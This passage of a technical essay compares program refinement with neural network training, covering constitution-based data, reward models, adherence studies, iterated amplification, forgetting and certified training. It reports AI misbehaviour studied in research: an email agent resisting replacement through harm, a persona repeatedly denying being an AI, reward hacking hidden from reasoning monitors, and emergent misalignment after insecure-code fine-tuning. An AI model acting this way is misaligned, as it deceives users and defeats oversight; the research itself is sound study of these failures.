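The team then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted those instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. Every example in the first dataset had obeyed the document, which was the obvious requirement, but the model did not learn enough from them to do the same.

An even more efficient dataset contained conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. To apply the method to the identity clause, a developer could start from the constitution's section on honesty. Claude would invent a user, perhaps a shop owner unsure whether the shop's chatbot should claim to be human. It would draft and improve the user's message, write a reply, then reread the reply alongside that section and rewrite it. Kutasov and colleagues tested how much the final rewriting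 mattered by training a model without it, and the rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that examples alone don't determine how a model generalises. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses. One copy's documents attributed the preference to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability explanation preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

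The same method had a large effect on a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. Training on documents about the specification, then on example conversations, reduced one model's rate of misconduct from 68% to 5%. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48%. On another model, however, training without the documents did as well once there were enough examples with reasoning.

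Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. With explanations added to five rules, one model reinterpreted the rules as an excuse for harm 2% of the time, down from 20%. With detailed sub-rules added instead, the rate was 12%. An explanation need not change which behaviours a rule permits. In the refinement calculus, specifications that permit the same behaviours are interchangeable, but training on them can produce different models, as it can with equivalent formulas in the differentiable logics.

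### Reward models as intermediate specifications

Examples are only part of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. A common formula for the prediction is

```
probability that a is preferred to b   =   1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))
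```

where r is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no particular score marks the point where answers become acceptable. If a model produces two answers that both break the document, training still favours the one with the higher score.

To serve as an intermediate specification, a reward model would need a threshold t with a guarantee attached:

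```
for every question x and answer y:
    r(x, y) ≥ t   ⇒   y obeys the document
```

If developers could prove that the scores matched the document, they could put the document aside and work from the scores, much as programmers work from a refined specification. Nobody knows how to prove this for a document in English, and the scores can fail to match it. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered their transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, for example, it worked even worse than their first filter. They suspect that the model was poorly calibrated for the situations in those transcripts.

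The grader can instead be a language model that reads the document itself, but the result then depends on how the model interprets the text. The three judges used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with one another on 68% to 77% of answers. Their kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it for leaving out established science.

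Graders can also agree on the wrong reading. Under the Model Spec, models should help prevent imminent harm, but with disclaimers and generic advice. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to withhold instructions that could save a life. The judges' reading is defensible, so the clause is at least partly at fault.

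OpenAI reduces such errors in its own evaluations by adding a short rubric to each test question. Guo and Wolfe (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Model Spec should be sufficient in theory, but they found that rubrics made grading more accurate. The team checks each rubric against human-labelled sample answers, which can expose a bad rubric before anyone relies on its scores.

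For the identity clause, a rubric would have to help the grader judge whether a question is sincere. If the grader treated every question to a named persona as part of a game, it would give full marks to a denial, and training would reinforce the denial. The average score would rise as usual. Training would meet Karpathy's condition for success, an automatic reward for each attempt, but it would reward the wrong behaviour.

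### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a measured example of a score that no longer matched its purpose. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. To estimate the effect, the company analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model.

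*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that words about hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote. The increase in shortcuts may also have had other causes.

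To see how this can look like progress, suppose that 10% of solutions took a shortcut at the start, that the share rose by the same 26%, and that the penalty applied only to shortcuts the reasoning mentioned:

| Share of all solutions | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Take a shortcut | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Take one and mention it, so incur the penalty | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Take one without mentioning it | 1.1% | 4.6% |

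On these assumptions, the penalty falls by about a tenth, while the behaviour it was meant to prevent increases by about a quarter. A developer using refinement would have had to prove that a solution contains no shortcut whenever the reasoning mentions none, and a single unmentioned shortcut disproves that.

The incident also resembles a frame error, like letting the search program change its array. The penalty was supposed to change the solutions and leave the reasoning alone, because people read the reasoning to find shortcuts. A developer can choose which text a grader reads, but a gradient update has no list of behaviours that must stay the same. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

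Developers monitor training, mostly through averages and periodic tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This could reveal a bad trend earlier, but detecting a trend is weaker than having a guarantee for each update. Training on a narrow task can also produce misconduct in unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

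### Measuring adherence

Nobody can prove that the earlier links hold, so most of the evidence comes from testing finished models. Ahmed and colleagues started from the minimal requirement that a company's model should obey the company's own document, as judged by another copy of that model. They wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from three companies. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 mostly everyday prompts, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197, then had an automated agent try to provoke violations over long conversations.

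| Study | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Answers that obey the company's document | Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% |
| Guo and Wolfe | Answers that obey the Model Spec | GPT-4o 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% |
| Jakkli and colleagues | Violations of Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4 15.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 2.0% |
| Jakkli and colleagues | Violations of the Model Spec | GPT-4o 11.7%, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning 3.6% |

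Newer models in these studies generally did better, but the percentages depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's recent models failed about one in eight everyday prompts but only one in 28 adversarial tests of compliance with the same document, probably because Guo and Wolfe counted an answer as compliant only if it scored 6 or 7 out of 7, so slightly flawed answers failed. Google's low figure in the first study is for the 2022 rules of Sparrow, a research chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how Google trains Gemini.

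Jakkli and colleagues could not determine whether the improvement came from training on the documents, from better training in general or from models recognising that they were being tested. Developers can also make a test less reliable by training on it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios like those in their blackmail test, the measured misconduct fell, but their separate automated audits showed no such improvement. They warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

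GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from observing a model, from process evidence, which concerns how its developer built it. It finds significant gaps in both. A refinement proof would be process evidence strong enough to make behavioural evidence unnecessary. Anthropic's account of its data pipeline is also process evidence, but supports a much weaker conclusion.

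Models still violate the identity clause. Jakkli and colleagues list questions about AI identity, when the model has a persona set by an operator, as one of the main remaining sources of violations. In one test conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 played a financial company's representative named Megan Rivera. The user asked five times whether Megan was an AI, and the model denied it each time. It said it was an AI only after the user threatened to close the account.

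The conversation shows that the model broke the clause, but not which step was at fault. The training data may have had too few personas of this kind, a grader may have rewarded loyalty to the operator, or later updates may have weakened something the model had learned. In stepwise refinement, a failed proof obligation would have identified the faulty step, but here the developer has to guess, change something and train again.

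### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, proposed a training method in which the argument for safety would itself run step by step. It addresses the problem that people can't reliably grade answers to questions they don't understand. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described the method in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). It alternates between two operations:

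```
B_n      =   Amplify(H, A_n)
A_(n+1)  =   Distill(B_n)
```

In amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones, asks copies of the current model to answer them, and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies form a system that is slow but more capable than the model alone. In distillation, developers train a single network to answer as that system would, but much faster. That network becomes the model for the next round.

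Let P(X) mean that X behaves acceptably. The argument for safety is then a proof by induction:

```
Base case:        P(A_0)
Amplification:    P(A_n)  ⇒  P(B_n)
Distillation:     P(B_n)  ⇒  P(A_(n+1))
```

If all three hold, every model in the sequence is acceptable. P has the same role as the invariant in the array search, which had to remain true after each pass through the loop.

The base case requires little, because A_0 can be a weak model that people can test thoroughly. Amplification resembles dividing a requirement among components. For example, to find the largest number in a list, a person can split the list in half, ask assistants for the largest number in each half and take the larger of the two. If both answers are right, so is the result, and the proof takes one line. It's much less clear that people can divide every important task this way, or that a group of well-behaved assistants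 always behaves well as a whole.

Distillation is ordinary training, and this is where the proof is missing. A network that matches B_n on the training questions may differ from it elsewhere. Even rare differences can accumulate. Suppose the distilled network disagrees with B_n on a fraction δ of questions, and A_n gives wrong answers at a rate e_n. Each question about a list depends on two answers from A_n, so

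```
e_(n+1)   ≤   2·e_n + δ
```

If there are no errors at the start, the bound after n rounds is (2ⁿ − 1)·δ. With δ = 0.1%, it is 12.7% after seven rounds and more than 100% after ten, so it no longer guarantees anything. The calculation also assumes that the questions each model receives resemble those in its tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection in 2018, arguing that an imperfect imitation of a safe system may lack whatever made the original safe.

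In his replies, Christiano accepts that distillation needs more than ordinary training. One remedy is to ask several copies of the network and take a majority vote. If three copies each err independently 1% of the time, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time. But the copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the person would have to vary the questions enough to make the errors independent.

Another reply is that B_n is more capable than the network in training and can supervise it closely. It can search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and might use tools that examine the network's internal workings. Christiano proposed adversarial training, interpretability and formal verification for this purpose. The first two can find failures but cannot rule out others. Verification could supply the missing proof, but only for properties that somebody can formalise.

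Christiano's most ambitious reply concerns corrigibility, the disposition to help people keep control of a system and correct it. He argued that a model with roughly the right disposition would help its developers notice and repair its remaining faults, so errors would shrink between rounds. If each round halved the existing errors before adding δ, the total would never exceed 2δ, or 0.2% in the example. The induction would then hold even with imperfect distillation, but nobody has proved that errors shrink this way in real training.

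The 2018 experiments tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, including finding short paths through a network of points. A program divided up the questions in place of the person. The trained models did about as well as models trained directly on correct answers, but needed somewhat more training. This shows that the loop can work where each question has a known answer and a known way to divide it, though behaving acceptably in a conversation has neither of these.

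Anthropic's data pipeline works similarly. Claude writes a better answer with extra instructions and after rereading the constitution, and training then teaches a model to give such answers without that help. Kutasov and colleagues report that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging evidence about the training step, for which there is no proof. In separate Anthropic work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents devised the corrective training themselves, but the company did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

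## What a single training step preserves

Whether training uses labelled examples, logical losses or reward models, each update is a small step against a gradient. Under suitable conditions, this step provably preserves an upper limit on the average loss, whereas a refinement step preserves every guarantee of the previous version. The difference matters if a network can lose correct behaviour while its average loss falls.

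### The descent lemma

The proof requires a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes gradually. Suppose there is a number β such that the gradients at any two settings of the parameters differ by at most β times the distance between those settings. Then for any move d:

```
L(θ + d)  ≤  L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·d + (β/2)·‖d‖²
```

The first two terms on the right predict the new loss from the slope alone, and the last is the most that curvature can add. A training step on the full set of examples is the move d = −η∇L(θ). Substituting it gives the descent lemma:

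```
L(θ_new)  ≤  L(θ) − η·(1 − βη/2)·‖∇L(θ)‖²
```

If the learning rate η is below 2/β, the loss falls at every step unless the gradient is already zero.

Like a refinement law, this guarantee has a side condition, η < 2/β, and a conclusion that holds wherever the step starts. Its conclusions can also be chained, so a thousand such steps preserve any statement of the form "the average loss is at most c". However, few requirements on a program are bounds on an average loss.

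### Training at the edge of stability

Practical training often violates the side condition. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives an exact formula for the change in loss when each step uses all the examples:

```
L(θ_new) − L(θ)  =  −(‖d‖² / 2η)·(2 − ηr)
```

Here r is an average of the curvature along the step. The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if it is above. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that with a fixed learning rate, the largest curvature of the loss tends to grow during training until it reaches 2/η, and then stays near it. From then on the loss goes up and down over short periods while still falling over longer ones. They called this the edge of stability. Litman shows it in a small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.5, where the curvature settles near 4.

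Litman also explains why training reaches this threshold. Adding up the formula over K steps gives

```
sum over k of  ‖d_k‖²·(2/η − r_k)   =   2·(L(θ_0) − L(θ_K))
```

If the loss can't go below zero, the right-hand side is at most twice the initial loss. But if the parameters keep moving, the squared step lengths on the left can add up to any amount. The left-hand side can then stay within that limit only if some steps have a curvature near or above 2/η. The argument doesn't apply to a run whose steps shrink quickly enough for their squared lengths to have a finite total.

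The mechanism is still under debate, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several competing explanations. It also reports that the threshold depends on the batch size and on momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes an early phase in which the loss falls at every step, after which it spikes and then falls only on average. So even the modest guarantee of the descent lemma often fails for individual steps in a run that goes well overall.

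### Correctness enhancement

It would be unfair to criticise a training step just for failing to preserve correctness, since a half-trained network isn't supposed to be correct yet. Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, describe a way of developing programs that makes for a fairer comparison. They call it correctness enhancement, and it reverses the roles of correctness and executability:

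| | Refinement | Correctness enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The specification | A program that always fails |
| What stays true throughout | The current version is correct | The current version is executable |
| What increases at each step | Executability | Correctness |
| When development ends | The program is executable | The program is correct |

Whether training belongs in the right-hand column depends on what counts as an increase in correctness. It seems to belong there because a network can run from the start of training, and each step is supposed to improve it.

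Benabdelali and colleagues define relative correctness using a program's competence domain, the set of inputs on which it meets the specification. For deterministic programs, Q is at least as correct as P if Q's competence domain contains P's.

One of their examples is a program that finds the square root of a whole number n, rounded down. It develops in three steps:

| Program | Inputs on which it is right |
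|---|---|
| Set x to 0 | n = 0 |
| Count x up from 0 until x² ≥ n | Perfect squares |
| Do the same, then subtract 1 if x² > n | Every n from 0 upwards |

Each competence domain contains the one before, so each program is more correct than the last. But the third program does not refine the second. Given 10, the second returns 4 and the third returns 3, so anyone using the second to round square roots up could not replace it with the third. Relative correctness allows this change because the specification doesn't require rounding up. Benabdelali and colleagues show that one program refines another exactly when it is at least as correct with respect to every specification.

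In refinement, a developer verifies each design decision once and then builds on it. Correctness enhancement lets later steps overturn earlier decisions, so the developer has to verify much of the new code again. Making a program slightly more correct may also require a complete rewrite.

Relative correctness can be defined in terms of reliability, the probability that a program is right on a randomly chosen input. Q is at least as correct as P exactly when it is at least as reliable for every distribution of inputs. If Q fails on an input that P handled correctly, Q is less reliable for a user who sends only that input. Training, by contrast, reduces average loss over only one distribution.

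### One training step on two examples

A classifier with two weights is enough to show how much this matters. It calculates the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "+" if the score is positive and "−" if it is negative. There are two training examples: A = (1, 1), with the label +, and B = (3, 0), with the label −. The loss is the usual logistic loss:

```
label +:   log(1 + e^(−score))
label −:   log(1 + e^(score))
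```

Training starts from the weights (0.2, 0) with a learning rate of 0.5, and every step uses both examples:

| Steps taken | Weights | Score of A | Is A right? | Score of B | Is B right? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.00) | 0.20 | yes | 0.60 | no | 0.818 |
| 1 | (−0.17, 0.11) | −0.06 | no | −0.52 | yes | 0.596 |
| 2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | −0.08 | no | −0.97 | yes | 0.528 |
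| 3 | (−0.40, 0.37) | −0.03 | no | −1.20 | yes | 0.485 |
| 4 | (−0.45, 0.50) | 0.05 | yes | −1.34 | yes | 0.450 |

The first step reduces the mean loss by more than a quarter and corrects B, but the new classifier misclassifies A, so it is worse for a user who mostly sends A. The competence domain changes from {A} to {B}. Neither set contains the other, so the step is not correctness enhancement.

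The step meets the conditions of the descent lemma. The curvature of this loss never exceeds 1.27, so a gradient step with any learning rate up to about 1.57 will not raise the loss. The lemma guarantees that the first step lowers the loss by at least 0.2, and the actual decrease is 0.22.

The two requirements are also compatible, since the weights (−1, 3) get both examples right, giving A a score of 2 and B a score of −3. A developer could move the weights in a straight line from (0.2, 0) to (−1, 3) without ever getting A wrong, and B would be right for the last five-sixths of the way. Gradient descent takes a different route because it follows the steepest decrease in the average loss.

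A smaller learning rate doesn't necessarily help. At a rate of 0.3, the classifier gets both examples right after the first step, so it meets its specification. The second step lowers the mean loss from 0.665 to 0.590 but makes the classifier get A wrong.

The gradients explain the conflict. If a small step follows the gradient of B's loss alone, the effect on A's loss is approximately

```
change in A's loss   ≈   −η·(∇L_A · ∇L_B)
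```

A small gradient step on B also improves A when the dot product of their gradients is positive. At the starting weights, the gradients are (−0.45, −0.45) for A and (1.94, 0) for B. Their dot product is −0.87, so a step on B harms A. Both scores depend on w₁, and lowering it improves B but harms A. A network with millions of parameters has far more ways to fit both, but its examples still share those parameters.

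Random batches weaken the guarantee further, because the descent lemma then applies only to the loss on the current batch. If the first batch contains only A, a step from (0.2, 0) with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers A's loss from 0.598 to 0.420 but raises the mean loss over both examples from 0.818 to 0.971.

Later in training, however, the descent lemma does ensure that correct answers stay correct. As with cross-entropy, a low enough loss rules out any wrong answer, and here a mean below 0.347 (half of log 2) is enough. With a learning rate of 0.5, the mean drops to 0.344 after the eighth step. The mean can only fall from there, so neither training example can become wrong again.

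With 50,000 examples, the same argument requires a mean loss below 0.000014. It also requires every step to use all the examples and a safe learning rate. Even then, it covers only the training examples, not the other inputs in the specification.

### Forgetting events

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often real networks lose a correct answer during training. They defined a forgetting event as a change from right to wrong on one training example between two updates. Checking every example after every update would have taken too long, so they checked each example only when it came up in a batch. Their counts therefore miss any forgetting event that later updates reversed before the next check.

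The researchers trained networks on three collections of images, with five random seeds for each. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks learned 91.7% of the training examples and never forgot them in any of the five runs. The share was 75.3% when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, and 31.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. These figures are stricter than an average over runs, because they exclude any example that was forgotten even once in any run.

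The same examples tended to be difficult across seeds. The number of forgetting events per example had a correlation of 89% between seeds. Photographs with unusual features were among those most often forgotten. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 images had random labels, each of those images was either forgotten at least once or never learned.

Temporary losses matter little if people use only the final network. The CIFAR-10 network ended up with an error rate of about 4% on new images, so it must have recovered most of what it lost. Refinement has temporary defects too, since its intermediate versions can't run. But developers release a network, train it further or replace it, and release the new version. If that version has lost a correct answer, its users get the wrong one.

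### Answers lost between versions

Researchers call such a loss, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, a negative flip. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of language models. For example, when asked which animal is the loudest on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

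The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the five updates, as a share of the answers that the old version got right:

| Benchmark | Task | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 5.2% to 55.2% |
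| HumanEval | Short programs | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | Short programs | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Changes in average accuracy don't show these losses separately, only the difference between answers gained and lost. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong, yet its accuracy was 2.1 points higher, so it must have correctly answered about 430 questions that Qwen2.5 got wrong.

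Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, especially on GPQA, where accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The highest figure for MATH is unusual, since no other update lost more than 20% on that benchmark. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the newest came out in April 2025. A much stronger model has less room for such losses, because if it answers 98% of a benchmark correctly, negative flips can make up at most 2% of the questions.

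A new version also differs from the old one by far more than one training step. It may have a different architecture and different training data. These rates show what a full version update preserves, and they don't isolate the effect of gradient descent.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) kept more of the process constant by fine-tuning the old and new models in each pair in the same way on the same task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, accuracy rose only from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2. But 10.27% of all questions changed from right to wrong, which is about 14% of those Llama 1 had answered correctly.

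One remedy is to train the new model a little further, with a penalty that depends on whether it predicts the next piece of text correctly. Where it does, the penalty keeps it close to the new model as it was before this extra training, and where it doesn't, the penalty pulls it towards the old model. This reduced negative flips by about 40% in the Llama update and raised accuracy. When the new version was much more accurate than the old, the reduction was usually only 1% to 5%, and in one case negative flips increased.

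*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Its method keeps a wide gap between the score of the right category and that of its nearest rival for the categories the classifier already knows. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) deals with training on human preferences, where a negative flip means that the new answer is worse than the old one. It adds a penalty that applies only when the model does worse than its earlier version.

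| Method | Test | Negative flips before | Negative flips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Ricci and colleagues | New categories on CIFAR-100 | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| Ricci and colleagues | New categories on ImageNet | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Summaries, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 48.2% | 23.1% |

The last row is among the best results for that method. Across all the datasets and judges that Zhu and colleagues used, between 16% and 47% of answers were still worse after the remedy. In all of these methods, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a lost answer, whereas in correctness enhancement a single lost answer would disqualify the step.

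Sheng and Lu kept the old model available and sent it the 10% of questions on which the new model seemed most likely to have regressed. No single warning sign of regression worked for every task and update. Only one of three tests showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems. The old model fixed some of the new model's regressions but also replaced some of its correct answers.

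A stronger remedy exists for tasks in which ordinary code can check each answer. In the array search, one comparison shows whether position i holds the value *v*. A developer can therefore try the old network first and use the new one only if that check fails:

```
i := old(a, v);
if a[i] ≠ v then i := new(a, v)
```

The competence domain of this program is the union of the two networks' domains. Whatever happened in training, the program is at least as correct as either network, so replacing the old network with it is correctness enhancement. But the developer has to keep the old network in service, and every further update adds another network to keep.

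### Changes outside the task

So far, the lost answers belonged to the task in training. A training step can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the task, because it has no frame, the list of what a refinement step may change. Someone who fine-tunes a language model to write code might want this condition to hold:

```
for every request x that has nothing to do with code:
    the new model answers x as the old model did
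```

Developers can easily set a frame for the parameters, meaning a limit on which ones may change, for example by training only an adapter. But changing even a few parameters can affect answers on any subject.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also asserted that AI should enslave humans, and when a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

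The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Even 6% is a serious change in behaviour that was never mentioned in the training examples.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with others they had trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example for a class. Neither kind showed similar misalignment. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters, as well as the code itself. They also tested a smaller model every ten training steps to see whether stopping early would keep the coding behaviour without the misalignment, and concluded that it would not.

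Restricting the adapter also doesn't limit which behaviours can change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect even with a single rank-one adapter, the simplest possible change to a weight matrix. Developers can't rely on inspecting the training data either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with known negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

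Nadaf compares two explanations for the spread. The first is that the model infers from bad examples what kind of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author everywhere. The second is that the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

Nadaf took a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been fine-tuned and identified directions in its internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing those directions throughout a fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no such effect. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. This supports the view that training uses something already in the model, although the evidence comes from only one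 model.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to construct a frame. Removing the directions from the model's activity prevented the misalignment, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour the run was meant to teach. When Nadaf applied the same restriction to the weight updates, which is closer to what a frame does, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, almost the same as without the restriction.

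He also measured the effect of the first update, using a product of gradients like the one for A and B. The first step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions, slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose did. But a step on ordinary chat pushed more strongly in the same direction, so most of this effect had nothing to do with insecure code. After full training runs, the models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version.

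Other studies support parts of this account or question how robust the effect is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned models rely on some of the same internal components. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend too heavily on subjective manipulations of a model's internals. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure it almost immediately, largely because of differences in answer length.

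This brittleness is a reason to doubt any particular misalignment rate, but it also makes the missing frame a bigger problem. If a detail as minor as answer length can determine whether unrelated behaviour changes, developers can't easily predict the effect from the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example.

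A strict frame, which requires every answer outside the training examples to stay the same, would also prevent much of what makes training useful. It would have blocked the improvement that Kutasov and colleagues achieved by training Claude on conversations in which it only gave advice. To allow such improvements while ruling out the effects of training on insecure code, a developer would need to specify in advance which unrelated behaviours may change, and how.

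## Attaching proof obligations to training

Ordinary training steps carry no proof of what they preserve, but researchers have found several ways to add one. The methods differ most in when their guarantee holds:

| When the guarantee holds | Method | What the developer proves |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | Certified training, ART | The finished weights meet the requirement |
| After every step | Checked or projected updates | Each new set of weights meets the requirement |
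| After every step | Bounds on reachable parameters | All the weights that training could produce meet it |
| For any weights | Layers and architectures that enforce a constraint | The design meets the requirement, whatever training does |

### Interval bounds

A proof about a particular set of weights has to cover a whole range of inputs at once. Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to do this. It replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Take this network:

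```
h = relu(2x − 1)        y = 3h − 1        for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

Since x lies between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. After relu, h lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds prove that y is at most 2.5 for every permitted input, and computing them takes little more work than running the network twice.

If a training step raises the weight 3 to 3.6, the upper limit on y becomes 2.6 and the proof is gone. In this case the property is gone too, because x = 1 really does give 2.6. But a proof can also fail when the property holds:

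```
y = relu(x) − relu(x)        for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The method treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, so it puts y between −1 and 1, although y is always 0.

One remedy is to split the input range. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, the method puts y between −0.5 and 0.5, and it gives the same limits for x between 0.5 and 1. This proves that y is at most 0.5, which the method could not prove using the undivided range. Proving that y is at most 0.01 takes 100 pieces. If a network had five inputs and each needed 100 pieces, the method would have to check ten billion combinations of pieces. Modern verifiers use tighter bounds and more careful splits, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

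### Certified training

The limits depend on the weights, so gradient descent can improve them. If the weight 3 in the first example becomes a parameter w, the upper limit on y is w − 1. The requirement that y be at most 2.5 then gives the loss max(0, w − 3.5). At w = 3.6, the limit is 2.6 and the proof fails. A step with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers w to 3.4 and the limit to 2.4, so the proof succeeds.

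Certified training applies this idea to large networks, usually image classifiers. For each training image, it calculates the lowest score the right category could get, and the highest score each other category could get, if every pixel changed by up to a fixed amount. It then computes the ordinary loss from those scores, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can therefore serve as the last objective in a chain like the one for logical specifications.

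De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the loosest bounds have worked best in training because they give a smoother loss, though one would expect tighter bounds to train better networks. Interval bounds also apply to more kinds of network than tighter methods do, according to *Position* (2025).

Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy, however. The best recent methods mix them with adversarial training:

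```
(1 − α) × loss at the worst input found   +   α × loss from interval bounds
```

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) change the first part in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They train one network adversarially, then train a second to give the same answers on attacked images as the first gives on clean ones. Konstantin Kaulen trained another set of leading networks for this year's verification competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

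For most methods, the table gives accuracy on unchanged test images and certified accuracy, both as percentages. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proved that the network gives the right answer under every permitted change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Adversarial training (accuracy only) | Interval bounds alone | Mixed loss of Melis and co-authors | Competition networks |
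|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 83.5 / 66.0 |
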